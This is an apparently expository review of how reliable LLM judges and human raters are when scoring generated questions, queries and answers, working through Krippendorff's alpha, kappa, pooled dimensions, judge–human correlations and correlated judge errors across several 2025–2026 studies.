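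Sometimes only one judge gives scores near the maximum. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two systems for answering questions about research papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one system close to 10 out of 10 on all four criteria, while GPT-5.4's scores ranged between 6 and 9. Knipper and colleagues published averages over their three judges, which would hide a judge that gave nearly everything a 5, as well as any favouritism by Gemini towards the two writer models from Google's Gemma family. A simple way to detect a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 is to include some deliberately leading questions, since a judge that gives those a 5 for freedom from bias isn't measuring bias.

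Dimensions with scores near the ceiling also raise the overall average and narrow the gaps between writer models. Large differences still show up. Qwen-2.5, for example, averaged 3.70 with 0.5 billion parameters and 4.52 with 7 billion. Knipper and colleagues describe a "modest but consistent" effect of prompt detail, but the averages for the four levels of detail run only from 4.341 to 4.354, and a difference of 0.013 points is hardly an effect.

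### One alpha for ten dimensions

To measure agreement between the three judges, Knipper and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha for four groupings of the questions:

| Grouping | Lowest alpha | Highest alpha | Groups below 0.667 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer model | 0.592 (OLMo-2-7B) | 0.702 (Qwen-2.5-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) | 12 of 19 |
| Question type | 0.621 (cause-and-effect) | 0.742 (conceptual) | 4 of 7 |
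| Question format | 0.600 (multiple select) | 0.729 (fill-in-the-blank) | 1 of 5 |
| Prompt detail | 0.665 (level 2) | 0.687 (level 1) | 1 of 4 |

By Krippendorff's thresholds, the scores for 12 of the 19 writer models should be discarded, and the rest support only tentative conclusions. Knipper and colleagues call their ratings "internally consistent", which overstates their reliability. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), which they cite for the statistic, describes an alpha of 0.76 as modest.

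Knipper and colleagues don't name the difference function they used. If they used the one for unordered categories, the figures understate how well their judges agreed.

The thresholds are also a little harsh here because they apply to individual scores, whereas the paper's conclusions rest on averages. If alpha behaves like an intraclass correlation, as it does for scores with equal steps, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over $k$ judges from the reliability $r$ of one:

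$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For three judges and an $r$ of 0.65, the result is 0.85. Averaging over questions also helps. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that human and model ratings agreed much better on each model's average than on individual samples of text. Knipper and colleagues' comparison of large and small writers is therefore more reliable than the score of any single question. However, averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judges share, which a later section covers.

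A bigger problem is that each alpha covers all ten dimensions. Krippendorff writes in his manual that alpha evaluates reliability "one variable at a time", and each dimension is a separate variable. Knipper and colleagues report 35 alphas, none of them for a single dimension, and don't explain how they combined the dimensions. They may have averaged ten separate alphas, compared the judges' overall averages for each question, or pooled all the scores. Pooling can make the judges appear to agree when they don't.

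Suppose two judges score a large number of questions on freedom from bias and critical thinking. For freedom from bias, each judge picks 4 or 5 at random, and for critical thinking, each picks 2 or 3 at random. Within either dimension alpha is 0. Now pool the scores and use squared differences. The judges differ by one point half the time, so the observed disagreement is 0.5. The pool contains equal numbers of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s, and two scores drawn from it at random have an average squared difference of 2.5. Therefore

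$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.5}{2.5} = 0.80$$

The judges reach Krippendorff's stricter threshold without reading any of the questions. Their scores need only reflect that questions tend to be unbiased and undemanding.

Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives a real example where the scores mixed different kinds of items instead of different dimensions. Four people rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Overall alpha was 0.786. It was 0.794 for direct answers but 0.097 for evasive replies, which were about half of the data. The raters could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent, but not which evasive replies were worse than others. Artstein compares this to people guessing the weights of elephants and mice, who will agree almost perfectly overall even if they can't tell a heavy elephant from a light one. He recommends reporting agreement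 separately for each homogeneous part of the data.

Pooling scores across dimensions can't explain all of the agreement between Knipper and colleagues' judges. For free-response questions, the ten dimension averages are fairly close together. Given those averages and whole-number scores, differences between the dimensions could produce an alpha, calculated with squared differences, of at most about 0.26, but the reported alpha is 0.686. If the researchers did pool the scores, the judges must also have agreed to some extent about the questions themselves.

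Knipper and colleagues' combined alpha does not show which dimensions the judges disagreed on. They might have agreed closely on correctness and hardly at all on practicality, or the other way round. Studies that measure each dimension separately find wide differences in agreement. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, alpha between model judges was as low as 0.42 on one measure. For factual correctness, it was 0.68 on answers to questions and 0.55 on summaries. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, the two judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.81 when counting whether an answer drew on at least two papers. On another criterion, they showed essentially no agreement about which answers were better. The judges scored only 26 answers, but the pattern is plausible because counting leaves less to opinion.

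Separate alphas would also need careful reading, because alpha, like kappa, can be low when nearly all the scores are the same. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports an alpha of −0.15 for speech clarity even though 90.9% of ratings were within one point. The paper treats simple agreement as the better measure for such dimensions, but agreement within one point is easy to reach when most scores are near the top of the scale, since a rater who gave everything a 5 would be within one point of every 4 and 5. Freedom from bias would probably have a low alpha in the virtual-lab study as well, and readers would need to see how often each judge used each score to interpret that alpha.

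It would also help to compare the judges two at a time, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* does. An alpha of 0.65 for three judges might mean that all three disagree moderately, or that two agree closely and the third differs from both.

### What four teachers thought of an earlier version

Before the main experiment, four middle-school science teachers in the Midwestern United States tried an early version of the system. Three of them had at least 15 years of experience. They found it easy to use when it worked, but 68% of attempts to generate questions ended in a system error. They found the questions relevant to the topic, but often not specific enough or not closely matched to the simulation's aims, so they had to edit and filter them.

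The model judges' scores for the later questions showed no such contrast. Specificity averaged about 4.5 at every level of prompt detail, practically the same as relevance. The teachers had seen different questions, so the disagreement doesn't show that the model judges were wrong. Knipper and colleagues had since introduced the seven question types, partly in response to the teachers' complaint, and this may have fixed the problem.

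Another possibility is that the teachers had a different idea of specificity from the one in the rubric. The rubric's criterion is whether a question is precise enough to elicit a focused response, and a question such as "What is pressure?" can meet it without having much to do with the simulation. The scores for conceptual questions, which ask students to define or describe one idea, fit this explanation. Knipper and colleagues observe that these questions tend to test general recall and are less specific to the simulation. Yet they averaged 4.56 for specificity, slightly above the overall level, and only 3.87 for alignment. The alignment scores are therefore a better measure of whether the teachers' complaint still applies.

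The judges could have scored the questions that the teachers had complained about. If those questions also averaged 4.5 for specificity, the specificity score clearly would not measure what bothered the teachers. If those questions scored much lower, that would be evidence that the judges could detect the fault and that the new question types had reduced it.

Without human scores, agreement between judges can't show whether their scores are accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues, about a related family of reliability statistics, that figures calculated without trusted labels describe the items and the checklist, not the judge's accuracy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. In another study it cites, several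 small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than a single large judge did. Using models from three companies was therefore sensible, but it doesn't replace having teachers score the questions.

Knipper and colleagues acknowledge that automated ratings may miss educators' preferences and the nuances of particular classrooms. They write that evaluations by practising educators "will be essential to validate instructional relevance".

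## Human agreement on shopping queries and on graph problems

Knipper and colleagues left human scoring of their questions for later, but two studies from 2026 did have people score generated items. Three experts who rated shopping queries reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 for realism and 0.42 for relevance. Two students who rated graph problems reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, or 0.90 with larger disagreements weighted more heavily. The studies also differ in their samples, raters and statistics, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean that people agree more about graph problems.

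### Shopping queries

In *PQR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated queries that an online shopping assistant would answer badly. Such queries are only useful for testing if real shoppers might ask them, so the researchers compared their method's queries with those of four other methods for realism. They sampled 50 queries from each method and added queries from real shoppers, for a total of 300.

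The three raters worked at e-commerce platforms and had experience developing shopping agents. They saw each query with its product and scored it on two dimensions:

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism: how far the query resembles what a real shopper would ask | Clearly artificial, like a command, a database query, a story or an expert's analysis | Plausible but a little unnatural, for instance too wordy, formal or awkward | Wording, intent and detail all match real shopping |
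| Relevance: whether the query relates to the product's category, attributes or use | Unrelated to the product | Partly relevant, with a weak or indirect connection | Directly about the product's attributes, use or purchase |

Unlike the ITC rubric, this one has an anchor for every score. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they trained the raters or hid from them which method wrote each query.

| Source of queries | Realism, mean (standard deviation) | Relevance, mean (standard deviation) |
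|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 2.69 (0.71) | 2.71 (0.60) |
| PQR | 2.50 (0.71) | 2.68 (0.60) |
| GEPA | 2.24 (0.73) | 2.21 (0.72) |
| ACE | 1.66 (0.51) | 2.48 (0.52) |
| TAP | 1.55 (0.68) | 2.68 (0.66) |
| PAIR | 1.51 (0.56) | 2.55 (0.51) |

Three language models also scored realism on a five-point scale. Their average scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. But on queries written with GPT-5 mini, the models scored GEPA slightly higher than PQR, while the experts preferred PQR.

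On a three-point scale, the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ are enough to work out how often raters used each score. The share of 1s is

$$p_1 = \frac{s^2 + (3-m)^2 - (3-m)}{2}$$

and the share of 2s is $(3-m) - 2p_1$. If the standard deviations describe individual scores and each source supplied 50 queries, the experts' realism scores were about 31% 1s, 35% 2s and 34% 3s. Their relevance scores were about 7%, 30% and 63%. Chance agreement was therefore about 0.33 for realism and 0.49 for relevance, and the reported kappas correspond to raw agreement of 72% and 70%. The experts agreed about equally often on both dimensions. Relevance has the lower kappa mainly because most of the queries were relevant.

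### Graph problems

A graph here is a set of points joined by links, like towns joined by roads, and a typical problem is to find the shortest route between two points. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write such problems for the GraphGym benchmark. Many of the tasks combine two to four simpler ones. An LLM judge, apparently the same model, then scored 265 tasks on four dimensions. The researchers removed every task that scored below 3 on any dimension, which left 202.

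| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Vague or self-contradictory | Key terms ambiguous, so the reader has to guess | Mostly understandable, with small ambiguities | Clear format, no guessing | Clear at once, with every edge case covered |
| Graph suitability | Graph contradicts the task | Right type of graph, but degenerate structure | Acceptable, with small mismatches | Suits all the subtasks | Ideal, and exercises the key behaviour of the algorithm |
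| Naturalness | Forced or contradictory scenario | Contrived or implausible | Plausible but generic | Convincing and right for the field | Highly realistic and practical |
| Answer uniqueness | Several valid answers and no rule for choosing | Alternatives possible in some edge cases | Usually unique, rarely ambiguous | Unique for every input tested | Provably unique |

To validate the judge, two computer science students, one undergraduate and one graduate, scored 20 randomly chosen tasks with this rubric. They couldn't see each other's scores or the judge's. The judge's prompt, as printed, has one short question per dimension and no anchors, so the judge may have had less guidance than the students.

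| Dimension | Between the students: kappa (weighted) | First student and judge | Second student and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.78 (0.79) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.78 (0.79) |
| Graph suitability | 0.75 (0.94) | 0.83 (0.89) | 0.57 (0.82) |
| Naturalness | 0.64 (0.58) | 0.55 (0.60) | 0.58 (0.70) |
| Answer uniqueness | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.73 (0.97) | 0.73 (0.97) |
| All four pooled | 0.84 (0.90) | 0.84 (0.89) | 0.77 (0.88) |

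Wang and colleagues use the pooled figures to argue that the judge agrees with people almost as well as people agree with each other. Pooling the dimensions inflates kappa here for all three pairs, as it can inflate alpha. Between the students, the plain average of kappa across the four dimensions is 0.79, or 0.83 weighted.

Naturalness is the dimension closest to the shopping study's realism, and on this comparison the two studies barely differ, with an unweighted kappa of 0.58 for the experts and 0.64 for the students. The students' figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only 20 tasks. If they gave identical naturalness scores on 16 of the 20, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.96. Much of the apparent gap between the studies therefore comes from comparing realism with pooled scores that include answer uniqueness.

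### What could explain the rest

The two students gave identical scores for answer uniqueness on all 20 tasks and agreed least on naturalness. Differences in training or the number of raters can't explain this, because the same two people scored the same tasks on the same scale. The reason may be that uniqueness, unlike naturalness, can be checked against facts. If a problem asks for the shortest route and two routes tie, the answer isn't unique. But the shopping study doesn't support this explanation. A rater can check relevance against the product's description, yet the experts agreed on it no more often than on realism.

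Kappa also depends on how much quality varies in the sample. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, nearly all the scores on one dimension were the same, and weighted kappa was −0.11 despite 78.6% exact agreement. On dimensions where scores varied more, weighted kappa was between 0.40 and 0.74.

The queries in Lu and colleagues' sample varied in realism, partly because TAP and PAIR come from research on attacking chatbots and tend to produce odd queries. This variation probably raised kappa for realism. Some of the agreement may only show that the experts could tell the methods' styles apart, and they might have agreed less about which of PQR's own queries were the most realistic.

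GraphGym's sample evidently also included some bad tasks, at least for uniqueness. Kappa between the judge and either student on that criterion was 0.732 unweighted and 0.966 weighted, so weighting cut the shortfall from 1 by a factor of about eight. This can happen only if the squared gap between scores is, on average, about eight times as large for mismatches expected by chance as for actual mismatches. Actual mismatches are at least one point, so the chance ones must typically have been nearly three points. Scores between 3 and 5 can't be that far apart, so some tasks must have scored 1 or 2, low enough for the filter to reject them. The students may therefore have agreed perfectly because uniqueness is checkable, or because the tasks that failed on it did so by a wide margin.

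Weighting explains only a little of the gap. It raises the students' pooled kappa from 0.84 to 0.90. It raises kappa a lot for graph suitability, where most disagreements were small, but lowers it for naturalness, where at least one disagreement must have been two points or more. Lu and colleagues report only unweighted kappa, but the estimated shares of each score put an upper limit on the weighted version. If the experts never disagreed by more than one point, weighted kappa would be about 0.79 for realism and 0.63 for relevance, both still below the students' 0.90.

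The effect of training is harder to assess because Wang and colleagues don't describe the "formal annotation training" they say their students had, and neither study has untrained raters for comparison. Training can also make raters agree on a bad convention. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, gives the example of annotators who agree closely but whose labels lead a model to miss quietly engaged students.

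Fleiss' kappa averages agreement over all pairs of raters, so using three raters instead of two doesn't in itself lower it, but does make it more likely that one of them is unusual. If two of the shopping experts had agreed at 0.84, as the students did, and the third had reached only 0.45 with each of them, the overall figure would be about 0.58. Lu and colleagues could have checked whether one expert lowered the figure by dropping each in turn. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports such a test on its annotators: alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whoever was left out, so no one person was responsible for the low figure.

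The papers therefore allow a clean estimate of the effect of weighting, but not of checkability, the spread of quality, or rater training. Checkability and the spread of quality are confounded in both studies, and training differs along with everything else. To separate these effects, the same people would have to rate a checkable dimension and a subjective one, before and after training, on samples with similar shares of bad items.

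### One word for different qualities

Studies can also use the same name for a dimension but define it differently, so their scores may not be comparable. The clearest example is GenCS, a dataset of instructions for selecting passages from documents. In *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write the instructions, and two students of language processing rated 105 of them from 1 to 5 for naturalness and specificity.

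In the ITC rubric, a specific instruction is detailed and focused. For Iskander and colleagues, it supplies every value that a tool needs. In GenCS, specificity measures how far the information requested lies from a document's main topic. The raters were told to picture the document's contents as a tree and judge how deep the instruction reaches:

| Score | What the instruction asks about |
|---|---|
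| 1 | The broad topic |
| 2 | A sub-topic |
| 3 | A fairly central detail |
| 4 | An anecdotal point |
| 5 | One isolated, highly specific detail |

For a long news report about a hurricane, the request "Select the name of the mayor's dog" would score 5, even though it is short and has no conditions. "Select every sentence about the hurricane's path, leaving out forecasts and quotations" is far more detailed but would score 1 or 2. On the ITC scale, the second request might well score higher than the first.

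High scores don't mean better instructions in GenCS either. Amar and colleagues wanted varied requests, so they treat the average of 3.1 as a good sign. A dataset maker who applied the usual pass mark of 4 would throw out every request about a document's main points. Amar and colleagues report no agreement figure for these ratings. Their kappas, from 0.59 to 0.70, measure whether people and models selected the same passages.

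The definition of naturalness also varies. GenCS requires proper grammar, while Lu and colleagues add typos to some queries, such as "audo" for "audio", to provoke bad answers and add variety. They call these typos realistic, so a query full of them could be realistic in one study and unnatural in the other. If raters apply such different definitions to the same badly defined dimension, they will disagree even if none of them makes a mistake.

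### Error or a real difference

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate the sources of disagreement. When an item has one true score, they write the score that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true score, $\beta_j$ is error caused by the item itself, such as ambiguous wording, $\rho_i$ is the rater's steady tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary noise from tiredness or distraction. Averaging over $n$ raters gives

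$$\bar Y_j = \mu_j + \beta_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\rho_i + \sigma_{ij})$$

Averaging shrinks the last term as $n$ grows, as long as the raters aren't all biased in the same direction, but it doesn't change $\beta_j$. If a tie in a graph problem is so hard to spot that every rater misses it, using a hundred raters instead of two won't correct the error.

Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks where the true score differs from person to person, so that $\mu_j$ becomes $\mu_{ij}$. Averaging then estimates the mean opinion of the particular raters, which may not match any one rater's opinion. Suppose half the raters type keywords when they shop and half write full sentences. The first half give the query "vacuum quiet rugs" a 3 for realism, and the second half give it a 1. The average is 2, the same as for a query that everyone finds slightly awkward. A majority vote would be no better,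 since it would reflect whichever habit was more common among the raters.

Real differences seem to be common when people judge preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between model responses, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and less than a quarter of those cases were pure error. Real differences also occur in tasks that look more objective. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings.

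Having people score the same items again a few weeks later would help distinguish noise from real differences between raters. A score that changes is probably noise. One that stays the same could reflect a consistent misunderstanding of the rubric or a real difference, and asking raters for their reasons should usually show which.

When raters disagree about answer uniqueness, at least one of them has made an error, and they should find the tie and correct the score. Realism is partly a matter of taste, but some of the scores can be checked because Lu and colleagues knew that real shoppers had written some of the queries. By the formula above, about one in seven realism scores for those queries was a 1, "clearly artificial". Either the experts misjudged how people shop, or the rubric penalises things that shoppers really type, such as bare commands, and adding more raters of the same kind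 wouldn't fix either problem.

When different types of rater really do disagree, it makes more sense to record their scores separately. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data with such disagreement, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining annotations. With separate scores, a dataset maker could keep a query that one group of shoppers finds natural, even if its overall average is below the pass mark.

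## When language-model judges agree with each other but not with people

Knipper and colleagues' classroom study reports how well three model judges agreed with one another, but not whether teachers would have agreed with them. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured how well model judges agree with one another, how well they agree with people, and how well people agree among themselves. They tested 42 judges, of which 15 were ordinary models and 27 were versions of them that the researchers had trained or prompted differently.

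Their first benchmark has 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored every answer from 0 to 2 for task quality and linguistic acceptability, and marked whether it contained hallucinations (unsupported content). The second covers health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, with scores from 0 to 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

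These scores all rate answers, not instructions, so the exact figures don't apply to a dataset like ITC. The method still works there, because it needs only a table of scores from several judges and several people. Linguistic acceptability, which means that a native speaker would find the text grammatical and natural, is nearly the same as ITC's linguistic applicability. Task quality means that the answer meets constraints a rater can verify, so its nearest equivalent for instructions is something like whether a query supplies every value a tool needs.

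### Three correlations

Mukherjee and colleagues calculated Pearson correlations between pairs of raters and averaged them:

| Dimension | Judge with judge | Judge with person | Person with person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

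For linguistic acceptability, two language-model judges agree with each other as well as two people do, but a judge and a person agree much less. The judge–judge and person–person figures alone are therefore not enough to establish that the judges could replace people.

Noise alone can't produce this pattern. If judges and people were all measuring the same quality, each with some random error, the judge–person correlation would be about the geometric mean of the other two, or 0.356. Dividing the actual figure by that expected one estimates how closely the judges' common opinion matches the people's common opinion:

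$$r_{\text{common}} = \frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ}\,r_{HH}}}$$

Here $r_{JH}$ is the correlation between judges and people, $r_{JJ}$ the correlation between judges, and $r_{HH}$ the correlation between people. The result is 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. The judges' scores therefore reflect a common standard for acceptable language that only partly overlaps with the one people share, and the match is imperfect even for task quality.

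The judges do worse on weighted kappa, which also counts differences in how raters use the scale. On task quality, it averages 0.339 between judges and people and 0.464 between people, so the judges reach 73% of the human level instead of 88%.

One example from the health benchmark suggests what the judges might be missing. A user says that the local health centre demands money for everything and asks how to complain. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the judges favour detailed guidance on filing a complaint, while people also want the answer to take into account that the user depends on the centre and may fear retaliation. The researchers picked such examples by hand, so they illustrate the gap but don't show what causes it.

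### Giving judges and people the same reference

It's common to correlate a judge with the average of several human raters, and to compare the result with the correlation between two individual people. This favours the judge, because an average is a less noisy target than one person's scores. If a rater correlates at $r_1$ with one person, and people correlate with each other at $\bar r$, the correlation with the average of $m$ people is

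$$r_m = r_1\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,\bar r}}$$

assuming that everyone's scores are about equally spread out. For task quality, $r_1$ is 0.418 and $\bar r$ is 0.474, so the formula gives 0.519 for an average of three people. Mukherjee and colleagues measured exactly that. The judges now seem to beat the human figure of 0.474, although nothing about their scores has changed.

To make the comparison fair, they held out one of the three people, averaged the other two people's scores, and compared both the held-out person and each judge with that average. They repeated this with each person held out in turn. They report the results as angles, treating each rater's scores for $n$ answers as a vector in $n$-dimensional space. Once each rater's average is subtracted from their scores, the cosine of the angle between two vectors is the correlation between those raters. An angle of 0° means perfect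 correlation and 90° means none.

| Dimension | Judges' average angle (correlation) | Held-out person's angle (correlation) | Gap | Judges' spread relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° (0.25) | 64.4° (0.43) | 11.0° | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° (0.29) | 63.8° (0.44) | 9.3° | 0.78 |
| Task quality | 60.7° (0.49) | 56.4° (0.55) | 4.3° | 0.69 |

For a single dimension, the angle is the correlation in another unit, and it can make ordinary results sound alarming. The held-out person is at 64°, so an angle of 75° is less extreme than its closeness to a right angle suggests. The best single judge did slightly better than the held-out person on task quality, but every judge did worse on the other two dimensions.

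Newer judges look better on English texts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. On all seven datasets with graded scales, these judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. But six of those datasets had several raters per item, and on four of the six, the judges agreed with the labels more than a single rater agreed with the other raters. For one set of chat replies, average weighted kappa was 0.65 between judges, 0.53 between judges and labels, and 0.46 between a single rater and the other raters. For essays by language learners, the corresponding figures were 0.38, 0.18 and 0.50.

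The judges have a small advantage here because they are compared with the average of all the raters, while a single rater is compared with the average of the other raters. Still, finding that judges agree more with each other than with people is clearly not enough to show that they are worse than people. That was true for both the chat replies and the essays, and only the comparison with human raters distinguishes the two cases.

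### Compressed scores

The last column of the angle table compares the spread of judges' and people's scores as a ratio of standard deviations, where 1 means equal spread. The judges' scores were less spread out than people's on all three dimensions, and most of all on task quality, where the judges agreed best with people. A judge can therefore rank answers in nearly the right order while using too little of the scale.

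Compressing a judge's scores towards the middle of the scale doesn't lower their correlation with people's scores, but it can change which instructions reach a fixed pass mark. Suppose people's scores average 3 out of 5, and a judge gives the same scores but moves each one halfway towards 3. A human 5 becomes a 4, and a human 4 becomes a 3.5. With a pass mark of 4, people keep the instructions they scored 4 or 5, while the judge keeps only those that people scored 5.

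Compression isn't always a fault, though. If judge and people have the same average, and the people's scores have a variance of 1, the judge's average squared error is

$$E = 1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

where $s$ is the judge's relative spread and $r$ its correlation with people. The error is smallest when $s = r$. A judge that correlates with people at 0.4 should therefore use only 40% of their spread, because with so little to go on, a bold score is more likely to be badly wrong.

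### Clarity on the health benchmark

The worst results in the study are for clarity, which most rubrics for instructions include. Raters judged whether an answer's language was clear, grammatical and easy to understand. The judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.081 on average, and weighted kappa was 0.030. Mukherjee and colleagues could test 28 of the 40 judges that scored this benchmark, because the other 12 had too few complete scores or gave almost every answer the same score. Only six of the 28 did better than chance. Completeness had the best results of the four dimensions, but its average correlation was only 0.121.

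This result supports only limited conclusions. The released data don't identify the 15 annotators, so the researchers had to merge their scores into a single reference, and nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed with each other. If they also disagreed about clarity, no judge could have done well. Language models wrote all the answers, probably quite fluently, so the answers may have varied little in clarity.

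Across the four dimensions, the ordinary models' scores had a correlation of only 0.180 with one another and 0.093 with people's scores, so shared opinion among the judges isn't the main problem here either. The results were more worrying when the task was to choose the better of two answers, with a kappa of 0.445 between judges but 0.128 between judges and people. An instruction dataset filtered by such judges could look consistent and still reflect preferences that its users don't have.

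### What training repaired

Mukherjee and colleagues tried to make three open models, each with 24 to 32 billion parameters, better judges of the health answers. They trained the models on 5,683 human scores, and some also on 2,935 human choices between two answers. None of the training questions appeared in the test.

Training mostly changed the spread of the scores. The three models' scores initially had 0.32 times the spread of human scores, and the best versions trained on both kinds of data reached 1.08 times. Their average correlation with people rose only from 0.081 to 0.132. By the formula above, ignoring any difference in average scores, the squared error rises from about 1.05 to 1.88 times the human variance. The trained judges' scores look more human because they use the whole scale, but they are further from the scores people gave.

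After training, the judges' accuracy scores were more than twice as spread out as the human ones, and their completeness scores agreed less with people's. The researchers split the change in each judge's scores into a strengthening of its old pattern, movement towards the human pattern, and everything else. Movement towards the human pattern made up at most 3.5% of the change.

Showing a judge some human-scored examples in its prompt worked better. With three examples, a trained version of Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, improved on all four dimensions and reached a correlation of 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5 without examples. The original Sarvam-M also reached 0.184 when given up to three examples, so the training didn't raise the overall correlation. It helped only on completeness, which examples alone didn't improve.

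Rescaling the trained judges' scores to match human scores never reached 0.184, even when fitted on 160 human-scored answers. Rescaling can correct a judge that is too harsh or lenient, but it can't improve how the judge ranks answers on any one dimension.

### Adding more judges

Averaging several judges helps in the same way as averaging several people. The formula for $r_m$ still applies, with the correlation between judges replacing the correlation between people. On task quality, the average of just two judges was closer to the two-person reference than the held-out person was.

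Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would match one person on the other two dimensions, which seems too strong. They extrapolated from panels of one to five judges by assuming that each extra judge's benefit shrinks by a constant factor. But on hallucinations, successive judges reduced the angle by 4.0°, 1.9°, 1.0° and 0.7°, so the benefit shrank more slowly as the panel grew. The averaging formula fits all five measurements to within about 0.3°, and it implies that ten similar judges would correlate with the reference at 0.45 and an unlimited number at 0.49, compared with 0.44 for the held-out person. On linguistic acceptability, an unlimited panel would roughly match one person.

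Their broader point still holds after this correction. One person is a weak comparison for an unlimited panel. By the same formula, five people would reach 0.63 on hallucinations, well above any number of these judges. Adding judges gives a more precise estimate of what the judges have in common, which people only partly share.

Other studies measure the problem through errors. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

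$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39. A formula based on that correlation makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number equivalent to only about 2.6. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

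Some of those errors are on sentences that people also disagree about, but Kohli found that the errors overlapped nearly as much on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Choosing one judge from each family didn't help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. People aren't fully independent either, and by a rough estimate, a panel of ten annotators was equivalent to four to six independent ones.

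Using more capable judges doesn't prevent shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges based on small open models, so the ten provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56. These three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

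A different design may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the three language models' answers on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The models had given the same wrong answer 96% of the time, while the researchers expected about 50% based on each model's general habits, such as scoring too low.

### Requiring two judges to pass an item

ITC's filter kept only the queries that two judges both passed. The reasoning behind such a rule is that a bad item has to fool both judges. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 20% of bad items. If their errors are independent, both will pass $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4%, of the bad items. If they make exactly the same errors, both will pass 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. In between, the share is

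$$P(\text{both pass}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is each judge's error rate on bad items and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The table uses correlations from these studies. They come from other tasks, so the results are only illustrations.

| Correlation between errors | Where it comes from | Bad items that both pass | Bad items that only one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 4.0% | 32.0% |
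| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 5.1% | 29.8% |
| 0.21 | Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 7.4% | 25.3% |
| 0.39 | Models from seven families (Kohli) | 10.2% | 19.5% |
| 0.56 | Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 13.0% | 14.1% |
| 1 | Identical errors | 20.0% | 0% |

The last column matters when only the disagreements are sent to people. With independent errors, people would see 32% of the bad items and miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.56, they would see 14% and miss 13%, so nearly half of the bad items that at least one judge passed would never reach a person. To find these, people also need to check some of the items that both judges passed, as Zhang and Zhu's annotators did for all of ITC.

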